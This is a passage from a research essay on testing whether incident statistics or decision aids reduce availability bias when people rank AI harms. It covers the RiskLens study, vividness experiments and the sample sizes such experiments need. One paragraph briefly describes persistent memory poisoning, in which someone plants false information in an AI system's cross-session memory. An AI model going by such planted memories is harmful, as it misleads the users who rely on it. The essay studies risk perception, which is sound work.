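Answers can also drift towards the middle. Suppose residents rate their concern about leaks at 9 out of 10 and about wrong advice at 4, then change the ratings to 6 and 5 after seeing a confusing table. The smaller gap could look like less distortion, but perhaps it shrank because they no longer know what to think. Better information about frequency should often spread estimates further apart, since the true frequencies here are 1 and 200.

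Some residents will just repeat the figures they saw. The German students could repeat theirs too, but they still relied more on forum posts to judge risk. So a figure copied onto the ranking form isn't evidence that the person used it. A follow-up a week later, without the table, would show whether residents remembered anything from it.

The last false sign of success is a large fall in the rank of vivid harms. If 30% of people rank leaks first with no story, and only 22% do so after the story and the aid, the aid appears to have removed 140% of the story's effect. Those residents may be ranking leaks lower because they were in the news, which is a new distortion. To detect this, the organiser can include a harm that is well publicised and common, and check that it stays near the top.

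Overcorrection is particularly risky for new or rare harms. Practitioners in Lambros and Wilson's study ranked persistent memory poisoning fourth. In this attack, someone plants false information in what an AI system remembers between sessions. The attack ranked sixteenth in the incident data because it is so new that the public record contains almost no cases. An aid that made the practitioners' rankings match the incident counts would score well on tau but could leave people unprepared for the attack.

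### Experiments on AI harms

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether giving people incident statistics, base rates or reflection prompts makes their ranking of AI harms less distorted. The closest is *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026), a study of a tool that finds past incidents relevant to a new AI product.

The 21 participants, graduate students and researchers with some AI experience, each chose or invented a product and drew a diagram of how they would assess its risks. RiskLens then showed them related incidents from the AIAAIC Repository, with imagined scenarios, suggested safeguards, and ratings of likelihood, harmfulness and urgency. They could revise their diagrams afterwards, and they rated their first and final plans on 11 qualities, including completeness, rigour and confidence.

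All 11 ratings rose. But people who have just spent an hour or two improving a plan will probably rate it higher whatever tool they used, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the tool's effect without a control group. They also didn't test whether participants ranked the risks more accurately. The likelihood rating describes how plausible a similar failure is in the new product, not the base rate of such failures. A tool that shows people five memorable incidents could increase availability bias while making them more confident.

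Other studies have used parts of the design:

- *Privy* (2025) describes a tool in which people rank the privacy risks of an AI product, with links to real incidents.
- *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) randomly assigned people to read about a use of AI with or without a description of a failure, then asked how likely a harmful consequence was.
- *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) showed people cards about the risks of health chatbots and asked how important each card was.

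Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines used random assignment and large samples, but they tested stories without an aid. The same is true of Ward and colleagues' *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, in which 1,794 people read about an AI harm, such as a deepfake or a harmful chatbot, through either one victim's experience or statistics. Concern about AI risks rose in both groups. It was 0.06 points higher after the victim's story, a small but significant difference that the story's vividness seemed to explain.

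A two-by-two experiment would need roughly 27,000 people for an 80% chance of showing that an aid removed 60% of an effect that small. Before testing an aid, researchers should therefore try several stories on a few hundred participants and choose one that clearly changes how participants rank the harms.
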